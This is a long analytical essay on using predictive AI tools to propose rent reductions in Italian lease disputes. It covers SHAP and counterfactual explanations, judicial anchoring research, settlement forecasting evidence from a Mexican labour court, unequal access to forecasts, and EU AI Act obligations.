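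2. Add the loss of income first. The average for tenants who lost 80% is 30%, so the loss adds 12 points. Then add the lack of support, which brings the figure to 40% and so adds 10 points.
3. Repeat in the other order. The average for tenants without support is 24%, so the lack of support adds 6 points, and the loss then adds 16.
4. Average each fact's two results. The loss contributes 14 points and the lack of support 8.

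The starting value and the contributions always add up to the model's figure, here 18 + 14 + 8 = 40. The size of each contribution depends on the order in which the facts are considered. Support halves the cut, so a lack of support makes a bigger difference to the figure when the tenant's large loss has already been taken into account.

With *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

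The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in *S*. v(S) is the model's average figure when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, it is always one half. The 21 features of the final A.I.A.Co. model can be ordered in about 51 billion billion ways. The formula reduces these to about a million sets for each feature, but that still requires a lot of averaging, so the software uses shortcuts.

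### What the contributions show about a rent

The starting value for the A.I.A.Co. forest is 0.179, a cut of 17.9%. For one of the leases that Parton and colleagues use as illustrations, the forest's proposed cut was 40%, so the features' contributions add up to about 22 percentage points. On the €123,200 that the Pesaro wholesaler owed for eight months, a 17.9% cut would be about €22,100 and a 40% cut would be €49,280. SHAP would divide the difference of about €27,200 among the features.

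Across all cases, the tenant's loss of income, the support received and the monthly rent account for more than 71% of the prediction. That figure is presumably based on each feature's average contribution, ignoring its sign, as a share of the total. The three may account for a different share of the 22 points in this lease, where an unusual fact may have counted for more. A display could list the three largest contributions for the case and combine all the others in one line, so that the total still comes to 40%. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed users down and left them less satisfied.

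The size of the reduction the tenant asked for was among the least important features. In the French alimony study, by contrast, the sums the spouses requested and offered explained much of the award. A real tenant's request reflects a lawyer's view of the case. If the program that wrote the Italian documents chose the request roughly at random, the judges had little reason to follow it. SHAP therefore shows what this forest learned from its panel, and a mediator should not conclude from it that requests don't matter in court.

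The contributions also depend on which other cases the average includes. If only one tenant in five, instead of half, had gone without support, the starting value in the two-fact example would be 14.4%, and the loss and the lack of support would contribute 12.8 points each. The lack of support would look as important as the loss, even though the tenant, the model and the 40% figure would be the same. For A.I.A.Co., the lawyers on the team decided how common each value was, so their choices affect every explanation.

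### What would change the figure

A counterfactual explanation for the same lease is easier to read. Under the two-fact model, the wholesaler's cut would have been 20%, or €24,640 instead of €49,280, if it had received support. The cut would have been 8%, or €9,856, if its loss had been 16% and it had received no support.

Proving that the wholesaler received support would save his landlord 20% of the rent, not the 8% the landlord might expect after seeing that SHAP assigned 8 points to the lack of support. The figures differ because SHAP compares the wholesaler with an average tenant, who may or may not have had support, whereas the counterfactual compares the wholesaler with and without support. The counterfactual is therefore more useful to a party deciding whether a fact is worth the cost of proving.

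The software finds counterfactuals by changing the input and running the model again. Parton and colleagues changed the three most influential features one at a time. For a loan decision, a user would naturally ask what would turn a refusal into an approval. An amount has no such turning point, so the user has to choose a target. A landlord willing to accept a 20% cut could ask what loss would produce it. Under the two-fact model, a tenant without support would get that cut after a 40% loss.

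These answers can mislead in two ways. The software holds every other fact constant, so it can describe a tenant who could not exist, such as one who lost almost nothing but qualified for generous support. A forest also changes its figure only when a value crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so reducing the loss from 80% to 78% might change nothing, even though the loss still matters a great deal.

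Each side can also choose the answers that suit it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes a "Rashomon effect", in which one opaque model yields several plausible explanations that contradict each other. Even true counterfactuals can favour different sides. For example, the landlord's lawyer might ask about support, while the tenant's lawyer asks about the landlord's other income. A court could reduce this problem by letting both sides question the model and showing them all the answers.

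### What the Italian survey measured

The A.I.A.Co. team surveyed 138 people with a legal background, who signed up online. About two thirds were judges, legal scholars or lawyers, and the rest included law students. Participants read an invented lease dispute and the model's proposed figure, then rated their agreement with the figure from 1 to 5. They then saw the three most influential features with their SHAP values and rated their confidence in the figure again. Finally, they saw three counterfactuals, each changing one of those features.

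After the SHAP explanation, the judges' confidence rose markedly, while that of some other groups hardly changed. Every group's average was at least 3. Participants rated the usefulness of counterfactuals at 3.72 on average, with judges giving 4.25 and law students giving the lowest score, 3.50. The judges also gave the highest ratings on every other question.

The group of judges may have been very small. They rated the presentation of the dispute at 4.37, and both of their averages are consistent with eight judges whose ratings added up to 34 and 35 (35 divided by 8 is 4.375). Sixteen or 24 judges would also fit, so we can't tell the number from the averages. If there were eight, one judge rating a point higher would have raised the average by 0.125. The judges who signed up may also have been more interested than their colleagues.

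The main problem is that the survey measured confidence, and a larger group would not have solved it. Participants rated the same figure before and after the explanation, and no separate group rated it twice without one, so some of the rise could come from being asked again. More importantly, the team did not include any figures they knew to be wrong. Greater confidence was an improvement if the proposed figure was sound but harmful if it was, for example, 15 points too high, and the rise would have counted as a success in either case.

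Explanations can increase trust in bad advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI* reviews a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept it even when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing only how confident the model was. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 participants and a bail model that relied on prohibited features such as race or gender. Participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when it came with a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same.

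*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explanations changed neither how often participants accepted AI advice about a shift plan nor how confident they were, though participants valued the explanations. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan, which suggests that they read the explanation instead of checking the advice. A judge could likewise study a list of contributions instead of the tenant's accounts. However, nurse scheduling is very different from a court, where the other party has every reason to point out a mistake.

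A better test for rents would give judges a mixture of sound and faulty proposals. The testers could enter an 80% loss of income as 8% in some of the faulty proposals and leave out a fact that everyone agrees is important in others. Only half of the judges would see explanations. The test would measure the share of faulty proposals that each group corrected and the share of sound ones that it wrongly changed. SHAP would probably help with the misread loss, because the judge would see "8%" beside the largest contribution. It could hardly help with the missing fact, because it shows contributions only for features the model received.

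Lawyers have been less enthusiastic when asked different questions. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal scholars several kinds of explanation for automated decisions, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, and used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to ask whether the explanations were complete, understandable and compliant with European data protection law. The scholars found them hard to understand and lacking in information. The A.I.A.Co. participants may have been just as unsure what a SHAP value meant, since people can rate an explanation as useful without understanding it correctly.

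### When SHAP gives a decisive fact no weight

The contributions can be arithmetically correct and still misleading. In another invented model, some leases contain a clause that fixes the rent cut at 20% if the government closes the business, and the model always proposes 20% for these leases. For leases without the clause, it proposes 10% if the tenant received support and 50% if not. The four combinations of clause and support are equally common, so the starting value is the average of the four proposals, 25%.

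Take a tenant who has the clause and received support. The model proposes 20%, and the clause is the only reason.

| Order | Clause | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Clause first | −5 points | 0 |
| Support first | +5 points | −10 points |
| **SHAP value** | **0** | **−5 points** |

According to these values, the clause made no difference and the support reduced the cut by 5 points. A tenant who relied on them might spend money proving that he never received the support, but the proposal would still be 20%.

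*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces errors of this kind to the averages from which SHAP starts, which include cases unrelated to the one being explained. If the model proposed 70% instead of 50% for tenants with neither clause nor support, the clause's SHAP value for our tenant would become −2.5 points and the support's −7.5, though nothing about leases with the clause would have changed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs regression models with continuous values that have the same fault, so a model that predicts a percentage cut is not exempt. Earlier examples used models with a few discrete inputs and outputs, which a defender of SHAP could argue did not represent ordinary models.

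SHAP measures how far each fact moves the figure away from the average, taken over all the orders in which the facts can be added. Zero is the correct value for the clause on that measure. But a landlord or tenant usually wants to know which facts the figure depends on, and could easily think that a chart headed "importance" shows this.

Another reply is to replace the Shapley value with a different measure. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining the answers to database queries, points to relatives of the Shapley value that give an irrelevant feature no weight. But deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple kinds of model, so no known method is fast in every case. No measure with this property can avoid this difficulty in general. A forest with 21 features might still be manageable, because the result concerns the worst case.

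The critics designed their examples so that SHAP would mislead, so the examples don't show how often it does so in practice. Nobody seems to have checked the A.I.A.Co. forest for this problem. A developer could check by comparing each SHAP value with counterfactuals. In the example, removing the clause changes the proposal from 20% to 10%, while removing the support leaves it at 20%. A tool could warn the user when changing a feature with a SHAP value near zero substantially changes the figure, or when changing a feature with a large SHAP value has no effect. This would catch many errors, though it could miss facts that matter only in combination.

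### Whether to use a model people can read

These problems arise because the model is too complicated to read. In a linear model, the weights are the explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite Cynthia Rudin, who argues that courts should use models of this kind to assess the risk of reoffending, and that explanations of opaque models are approximations. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen go further and call such explanations "fool's gold".

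The usual argument against requiring readable models is that complex models can be more accurate, because they can find patterns that simple ones miss. A court that insists on readable models might also have to do without language models. Readable models can cost more to build, because people have to do work that a more complex model does by itself. Metikoš and van Domselaar show that whether an opaque tool is acceptable depends partly on what legal procedure is for. Someone who weighs only costs and benefits could accept one if it saved enough court time, at least in small disputes, but someone who thinks a litigant has a right to a correct decision could not trade that right for savings. Even on the first view, it is more valuable for parties to be able to find a tool's mistakes when many courts use it, because the tool repeats those mistakes in many cases.

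Accuracy is a weak reason to use the forest for the Italian rents, because the linear model did about as well. The team kept the forest for more complicated disputes, which is a reason to try one again when data on them exist, but not to give today's landlord and tenant a figure they can't check. If a later forest were one point more accurate on new cases, the difference would be €1,232 on the Pesaro rent, and a court could decide whether that gain justified losing a readable formula.

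A linear model is limited because each fact has the same effect in every case. Fitted to the four tenants in the two-fact example, it would propose 36% for the wholesaler instead of 40%, because it can't express that support halves the cut. Yet the rule "half the loss, halved again with support" is also easy to read. Developers can write a few such interactions into a formula, or use a small decision tree or a points table. They could also run the forest as a check and ask the judge to look more closely whenever its figure is far from the formula's.

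A readable formula can still contain a proxy, such as low rent, but a tenant can see the proxy's weight and ask why it was included.

### Code, causes and legal reasons

A party who asks for an explanation may want the model's code, the factors that produced its figure, or the legal reasons for the award. European law gives some rights to an explanation of AI systems, but the document a party needs depends on what they want to challenge.

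With the code, the trained model and the data, an expert can confirm that the software produces the figure the court received, test the model for bias, and find out whose decisions it learned from. A landlord could use this information to object to the use of the tool in any rent dispute, for example because so many of the judges on its panel sat in Naples. But it wouldn't explain why his own tenant got 40%, and Parton and colleagues accept that reading the code or the weights can't do that for a forest. Published error rates wouldn't explain it either. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, the ADELE system, a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict outcomes, gives its users only this general kind of information.

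A party who knows which inputs produced a figure can challenge them. A landlord who sees that most of a proposed rent cut comes from an 80% loss of income can produce accounts showing a loss of 50%. A tenant can argue that the monthly rent should not affect the percentage. Either can point out that online sales are missing from the list of factors. These challenges require a *faithful* explanation, one that describes what the model actually did. If the explanation is only plausible, the parties may spend the hearing arguing about a feature that hardly affected the figure. They also need to know that the judge consulted the tool. *Enabling contestation* points out that unexplained use of a system can itself prevent litigants from challenging evidence or arguments.

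A SHAP chart shows how a model calculated a figure, but it doesn't give a legal reason for the award. For example, "the loss of income added 14 points" doesn't establish whether a landlord ought to bear any of that loss. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would rely on correlations, such as patterns in the wording of legal texts, and so could not supply the kind of reasons a valid judgment needs. This objection to AI judges has less force against a proposal that a judge may reject. It still means, as Parton and colleagues agree, that a judge can't justify the award by attaching the SHAP chart.

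*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) proposes to bring the two closer by having software explain its results as legal arguments, with claims, the rules that support them, and exceptions. For the Pesaro lease, the claim might be that the rent should fall by 40%, because landlord and tenant should share equally a loss whose risk neither accepted. An exception might apply if the wholesaler could have sold more stock online. The landlord could then challenge the rule, the facts or the failure to apply an exception, much as he would in court. The paper hypothesizes that this approach is better than others. The approach suits a system built from rules, like the Dutch formula, better than one that learned from examples. A random forest does not calculate its figure from a rule of equal sharing, so an argument based on that rule would be a justification added afterwards.

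Language models make such justifications easy to produce. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system that instructs a language model to sort cases by whether they are grounded in law and to give specific reasons. Whether those reasons produced the result matters more for some challenges than for others. A landlord who thinks the law doesn't allow a 40% cut can challenge the stated reasons regardless of how the model reached the figure. A landlord who suspects that the figure depends on his nationality needs to know how the model reached it, because the written reasons are unlikely to mention nationality.

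Judges' own reasons can also fail to explain the amount, as they did in the Rome restaurant case. A judge who adopts a model's figure of 40% and writes only that the tenant's losses were heavy has not explained the amount either, and a SHAP chart explains it only by how other judges tend to decide. The judge would have to state which of the model's facts are legally relevant, whether the evidence proves them, and why they justify 40% rather than 30%, so that the landlord has reasons to challenge on appeal.

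## How a proposed figure affects judges and mediated settlements

A proposed rent cut of 40% doesn't bind the judge, but a judge who would otherwise have ordered 20% may order 28% without noticing the proposal's influence. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it. Parton and colleagues rely on the judge to correct a wrong or biased proposal, but a judge already influenced by the proposal may correct it too little.

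### Anchoring in judges' awards

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), gave US federal magistrate judges a hypothetical case in which a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff. The company admitted liability, so the judges had to decide only the amount of damages. One group just chose an amount. The other first ruled on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all the judges in this second group refused the frivolous request, but the group's average award was $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 in the first group. The groups had 50 and 66 judges, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

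*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes a later experiment in which administrative law judges set damages for an employee whose supervisor had racially abused her and then fired her. The employee mentioned a similar case from a television show. Judges who also read that the award in that case was $415,300 gave a median of $50,000, while those who did not gave a median of $6,250.

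*Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2007) reports the experiment closest to contract adjustment, in which bankruptcy judges set a new interest rate on a loan. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that the new rate should be the prime lending rate plus an allowance for risk, and that the original rate was irrelevant. The 54 judges who did not know the original rate chose 6.33% on average, while the 49 who were told that it was 21% and irrelevant chose 7.13%. If the original rate had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the other two results.

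The last column of the table shows how far the anchor moved the judges' figures, as a share of the distance between the anchor and the figure they chose without it.

| Decision | Without the anchor | Anchor | With the anchor | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury award (average) | $1,249,000 | $75,000 | $882,000 | 31% |
| Award for mental anguish (median) | $6,250 | $415,300 | $50,000 | 11% |
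| Interest rate (average) | 6.33% | 21% | 7.13% | 5% |

If the same shares applied to rent, a judge who would have cut it by 20% but then saw a proposal of 40% would order a cut of between 21% and 26%. The three experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but a plausible reason the interest rate moved least is that the judges had a rule to start from. Judges in Italy have no such rule for setting rent cuts.

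Other researchers have also found this effect. A meta-analysis summarised in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* put the average effect in legal experiments with a control group at 0.58 standard deviations, though it found signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. If judges' figures for the same lease had a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of that size would be almost 9 points. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that even the number in a street address influenced a sample of 563 judges.

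The judges should have ignored these anchors, but a model's proposal contains information about what other judges order. A judge whose own figure is unusually high or low may reach a fairer award by moving towards the proposal. But the judge may also move towards a bad proposal, such as one based on a misread figure for lost income.

Judges encounter anchors even without a model. The Rome judge heard the restaurant ask for 50% off a year's rent and the landlord's lawyer offer the equivalent of 7.5%. Rachlinski and colleagues think sensible competing figures can make awards more stable, so a good proposal might keep an extreme demand from swaying a judge.

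### What judges do with algorithmic advice

Research on real algorithmic advice has found much weaker effects, but most of it concerns criminal cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who received none. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions after seeing the advice in only 7% of cases. Another study found that a tool's influence on sentencing declined over time.

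Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The 70% figure is compatible with this conclusion, because judges may have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway.

But these results are only modestly reassuring about rent cuts. A bail judge usually chooses between a few options, so advice that makes release seem slightly riskier often doesn't change the decision. A judge who sets an amount can adjust it by a few points in every case, so a tool could shift many awards a little even if it rarely persuaded a judge to reverse a decision.

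The review also shows that judges who are free to depart from advice don't always improve on it. In a study of 62 bail judges, those who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the researchers had to collect separately from the case reports. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which hardly predicted misconduct.

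In a much larger experiment that included civil cases, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant based on Pakistani rulings and statutes, along with training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Training in how to use JudgeGPT increased its use fourfold. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

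Judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and improve their drafts. In about a fifth of requests, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, they asked it to evaluate a decision or draft the reasoning on its own. Judges who received the specific training were more likely to decide for themselves and use the assistant only for the write-up. This is encouraging, but the main results concern the number of cases and the quality of the writing, and don't show whether an AI suggestion changed the amount anyone received.

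The public may not object if judges check proposed figures carelessly. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human. Overall, the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, though in some groups it only shrank. A court therefore has to check how judges use a proposed figure, because it can't rely on public criticism to keep them from simply adopting it.

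### Designs that may weaken the pull

One possibility is for the judge to write down a figure before seeing the proposal. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a similar suggestion by Judge Mark Bennett for American sentencing guidelines, but they have not tested it. An advantage is that a court could then measure the proposal's influence. If a judge writes down 20%, sees a proposal of 40% and orders 28%, the proposal has a weight of:

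(28 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 40%

However, a judge who has committed to 20% may defend it even when the proposal rests on a fact the judge overlooked.

Another option is to show a range instead of a single figure. A range of 9% to 41% makes the uncertainty clear and gives the judge no single number to copy, but its ends can also act as anchors. In one of the experiments from 2015, judges awarded more when they knew of a legal cap on damages, although a cap is only an upper limit. A tenant's lawyer could likewise quote the 41% as though it were a normal award.

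The evidence is mixed on whether requiring judges to explain their decisions, as they already must, reduces anchoring. Some psychological research has found that people who must justify a choice rely less on anchors. But when administrative law judges had to explain their awards in the case with the television show, the effect did not shrink. Warning people about anchoring also does little to reduce it.

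A court could also show the judge earlier awards alongside the proposal. Rachlinski and colleagues tested something similar with 242 judges in Ohio, 226 of whom set an award for a teacher who had lost his right arm. In some versions the teacher mentioned a television case with an award of either $150,000 or $10 million. Half of the judges also read about real awards of $214,000, $1.05 million and $11 million for other injuries. The table shows the median awards.

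| Amount in the television case | Without the three awards | With the three awards |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| None | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The comparison awards removed the high anchor's effect on the median but not the low anchor's. They also raised the median by $250,000 for judges who had seen no amount from the television case, so they may have introduced one distortion while correcting another. Whoever chooses the examples shown with a rent proposal could influence the judge as much as the model does.

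The Italian method would make a direct test fairly simple. Researchers could give all the judges the same invented lease, with a proposed adjustment of 20% for one group and 40% for the other. If the first group then ordered 24% on average and the second 32%, the 8-point difference would be 40% of the 20-point difference between the proposals. Repeating the test with each design would show which one reduces that share.

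### How a forecast changes the room for agreement

Suppose a tenant owes €60,000 in rent for the disputed period and a trial would cost each side €4,000, which the winner can't recover. The tenant expects a 40% cut, or €24,000, and would accept no less than €20,000 to avoid the trial. The landlord expects a 20% cut, or €12,000, and would grant no more than €16,000, so they can't agree.

The parties' expectations differ by €12,000, but a settlement would save only €8,000 in costs, so the gap is too wide for them to settle, as in Priest and Klein's model. A mediator now shows both parties a forecast of 30%.

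| What the parties believe | Tenant's minimum | Landlord's maximum | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant expects 40%, landlord 20% | €20,000 | €16,000 | None |
| Both move halfway to the forecast of 30% | €17,000 | €19,000 | €2,000 |
| Both accept the forecast of 30% | €14,000 | €22,000 | €8,000 |

The parties can settle without fully accepting the forecast, for example if the tenant comes down to 35% and the landlord goes up to 25%.

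A forecast can also remove room for agreement. Suppose both parties expected 30% from the start, and the tool forecasts 50%. If only the tenant believes it, the tenant will accept no less than €26,000, while the landlord will still pay no more than €22,000. If both sides fully accept the forecast, they have €8,000 of room in this example whatever the forecast is, equal to the costs they save by settling.

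But that is also true of a wrong forecast. If a judge would order 30% and both parties believe a forecast of 20%, they will settle somewhere between €8,000 and €16,000. At the midpoint the tenant receives €12,000, instead of €18,000 with an accurate forecast. A trial would have left the tenant €14,000 after costs, €2,000 more than the settlement. The landlord pays €12,000 instead of the €22,000 that a trial would have cost.

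Neither party does worse by settling at the forecast figure than by going to trial if the forecast's error costs them no more than the trial would have. Here the limit is €4,000, or 6.7 percentage points of the €60,000. The A.I.A.Co. forest's average error was 10.85 points, so many of its forecasts could miss by more than the limit. The same error would do less harm relative to the savings if legal costs were higher or the rent were lower. A moderately accurate tool is therefore better suited to small disputes, where a trial would use up much of the money at stake.

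### Evidence from a Mexican labour court

Forecasts can help settle real cases. For *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) worked with Mexico City's labour court, which mostly hears claims by dismissed workers for severance pay. They trained simple models on concluded cases (5,005 in the later phases) and gave some workers and employers, but not others, a personalised forecast of the outcome.

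The parties badly needed better information. In the first phase, the workers' side put its chance of winning at 79% on average, and the employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%, for a total of 147%. The model estimated the workers' chance at 41%. Workers also greatly overestimated the amount they would receive.

The forecast raised same-day settlements by 75%, and the difference between the groups was still present in the files about 42 months later. But the forecast worked only when the worker attended the hearing in person, which happened in 18% of cases. Lawyers apparently did not pass it on to their clients. Most private lawyers received an initial fee and a share of the award, so they could profit from filing a weak case that the client would have done better to settle or never bring. This is a good reason to show forecasts in rent disputes directly to the landlord and tenant.

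In the first phase, both sides received the same sheet. In the second, each side received an expected settlement amount and a warning about going to trial. Workers saw how often people in similar cases collected nothing, while employers saw the average amount paid to workers who won. Both figures were accurate, but each made trial look worse to the side that received it. The effect on settlement was about the same as in the first phase. The hearings came at a different stage, so the two phases are not strictly comparable, but the result gives a mediator little reason to prefer selective information over a sheet that both parties can check.

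The typical worker benefited from the forecast. By 2020, workers in the treated group had settled more often and lost less often, while the share who had won a judgment was almost the same. Most of the extra settlements therefore seem to have replaced losses.

A forecast based on past results also carries the injustice in those results into the settlement. Workers in the older cases collected on average only about half of the legal minimum, partly because they could not prove cash wages and partly because employers avoided paying. Sadka and colleagues accept that their forecasts include such biases, but argue that workers still make better decisions if they know how the court really operates. That argument is convincing for a worker who has to choose now, but it would be a poor reason to treat the forecast as a fair amount.

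### What is different in mediation

A judge's award is public in many systems, comes with reasons, and is usually open to appeal. A mediated agreement is normally confidential and contains no reasons for the amount. The parties usually can't appeal it, though a court may set it aside for fraud or duress. If a forecast was 10 points too low, the tenant may never find out, and the model's developer has no court judgment to compare it with. The same error could affect many agreements before anyone notices.

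The right to refuse a settlement gives less protection to a party who would lose more by going to trial. Suppose the forecast of 30% in the earlier example is correct, but the tenant would lose another €4,000 in a trial because the business needs cash immediately. The tenant's minimum falls from €14,000 to €10,000, and the midpoint of the possible agreements falls from €18,000 to €16,000. An accurate forecast does not correct this imbalance. If the mediator presents the figure as what the court will order, a tenant without a lawyer may not realise that it is uncertain or that they can refuse it.

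A mediator can reduce the pressure by giving both sides the forecast and its range early enough before the meeting for them to correct the facts and get advice. The mediator could also wait to discuss the forecast until each side has explained what it needs, because a single percentage draws attention to this year's rent when both parties might prefer a longer lease or a delayed payment.

If the talks fail, the figure should also be kept out of court. In two of the experiments that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, judges imagined leading a settlement conference before they decided the injury case. Those who learned that the plaintiff would have accepted $175,000 awarded less than judges who heard no figure, and those who learned that the plaintiff had demanded $10 million awarded more. This happened even though the materials reminded them of the rule against using such information. The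 researchers suggest having one judge lead the settlement talks and another decide the case. In the Rome restaurant case, the same judge did both.

### Tools for parties, mediators and arbitrators

Some of these tools are for people without a lawyer. *Conflict Analytics*, by Cohen, Dahan and Rule, describes the Conflict Analytics Lab at Queen's University in Canada. The lab has built tools that predict notice periods and whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, as well as a prototype for small claims. Users of the prototype answer questions about their circumstances, and it forecasts how a court is likely to resolve the dispute. The lab has offered tools for workers through a free website, MyOpenCourt.

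JusticeBot, from the Cyberjustice Laboratory at the University of Montreal, covers disputes between landlords and residential tenants in Quebec. Users answer questions about their problem and receive the relevant rules along with similar earlier decisions. They have to do more of the comparison themselves than they would with a single predicted amount, but they can see how the earlier cases differ.

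Online marketplaces have gone much further with automation. Cohen and colleagues report that eBay handles more than 60 million disputes a year, and that algorithms resolve 90% of them without an employee. For the harder ones, Tsurel, Doron and colleagues (2020), in *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction*, built a model to give eBay's arbitrators a first indication of whether the buyer or the seller should win. When it predicted a win for one of the two sides, it was right 89% of the time. The arbitrators follow detailed guidelines and, according to their managers, would mostly agree with each other. The researchers also left out settlements and partial refunds, which are more like a rent reduction. They acknowledge that people tend to follow specific advice instead of their own judgment.

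Arbitration bodies have begun to use generative AI for the decision itself. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI Arbitrator for disputes that depend only on documents. According to techyes' *Ai judges arbitration*, it takes the parties through their dispute and drafts a decision on who should win and why, with a human involved at every stage, including the final award. The human reviewer therefore starts from a complete draft decision, which may be harder to disregard than a single number. A documents-only procedure would not always suit a contested rent reduction, which would often need witnesses or an examination of the accounts.

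No one seems to have published a trial of these services like the Mexican one, which compared what people received with and without a forecast. Numbers of users and resolved cases can't show whether tenants or employees got better terms.

### Who gains most from forecasts

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that frequent litigants have an advantage over parties who go to court only once. They know the procedure, can spread their costs over many cases, and can accept a loss in one case to gain in others. Forecasts could increase this advantage. If a tool costs €20,000, a company with 200 leases pays €100 per lease, while a tenant with one dispute would pay the full €20,000.

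Data may be harder to share than software. A large landlord or insurer can learn from records of its own settlements, but the other side can usually see only published rulings. A frequent litigant can also settle the cases it expects to lose and take the others to judgment. The published rulings would then favour it more, and so would a model trained on them.

Unequal information can have a large effect. In the earlier lease example, €60,000 of rent is in dispute. If a judge would cut it by 30%, and the landlord knows this from a forecast while the tenant expects only a 15% cut, the tenant would accept anything above €5,000. The landlord can then offer €6,000, although he would pay up to €22,000 to avoid a trial. If the tenant also sees the forecast, the tenant's minimum rises to €14,000, a gain of at least €8,000 over that offer.

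The strongest reason for giving both sides forecasts is that they may help the less informed party. The Mexican experiment supports this, since the workers who benefited were mostly using the court for the first time and many did not know their basic rights. Lera and colleagues also suggest that forecasts could reduce information gaps between litigants, though a party with better private records would keep some of its advantage.

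Free access to the software is therefore not enough. Both parties would need the same forecast, the error rate for cases like theirs, and someone who can explain which facts are missing. An individual tenant would also need the kind of settlement figures that large landlords already have. A published formula like the Dutch one avoids much of the problem, though a tenant may still need help with the accounts.

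## Legal responsibility, disclosure and appeal

Suppose a judge in Italy orders a 40% rent cut for the shoe wholesaler in Pesaro, as proposed by the court's predictive tool. The landlord, Mario Bianchi, loses €49,280 of his €123,200 rent for the eight months, and the rent is his only income. The developer who trained the model, the court or ministry that installed it, and the judge who adopted its figure each have different duties to him. He would have far fewer rights if he had accepted the same cut in mediation.

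### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its duties to systems it classes as high-risk. These include, under point 8 of Annex III, systems meant to assist a judicial authority "in researching and interpreting facts and the law and ..." to a particular case, and systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". A recital limits the dispute-resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a signed settlement does. A tool that a landlord or tenant buys to prepare for negotiations seems to fall outside point 8, even if the mediator later sees the figure it produces.

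Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A developer could argue that a proposed rent cut is only preparation, because the judge still assesses the case.

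That argument is weak, because the judge has to decide the size of the cut and the proposal is meant to influence that decision. Miele, in *Digitalizzazione della giustizia, intelligenza artificiale e autogoverno*, reports that Italy's judicial council considers even a research tool that suggests the prevailing interpretation of the law to be outside the exemptions. A tool that suggests the prevailing amount goes further than such a research tool.

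The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles individuals, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. The A.I.A.Co. model uses the share of the landlord's income that comes from the rent as an input, so it arguably profiles Mr Bianchi.

A developer would have a better case for exemption if the judge had to write down a figure first and the tool only reported whether it was unusually high or low. That use resembles the third exemption, though the ban on profiling could still rule it out. A printed formula that the judge works out by hand probably isn't an AI system, even if a computer once calculated its weights. The Act therefore gives courts another reason to prefer a readable formula.

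If the tool is high-risk, these are the main duties:

| Duty | Who owes it | What it means for the Pesaro proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developer | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data and examine them for bias, such as the large share of Naples judges on the A.I.A.Co. panel |
| Instructions | Developer, to the court | State how accurate the tool is and what it is suitable for |
| Records | Developer and court | Log each use automatically and keep the logs for at least six months |
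| Human oversight | Developer and court | Make sure the judge understands the tool's limits and can ignore its figure |
| Notice | Court, to individuals | Tell Mr Bianchi that the tool assisted in a decision about him |
| Explanation | Court, to an affected person who asks | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision |

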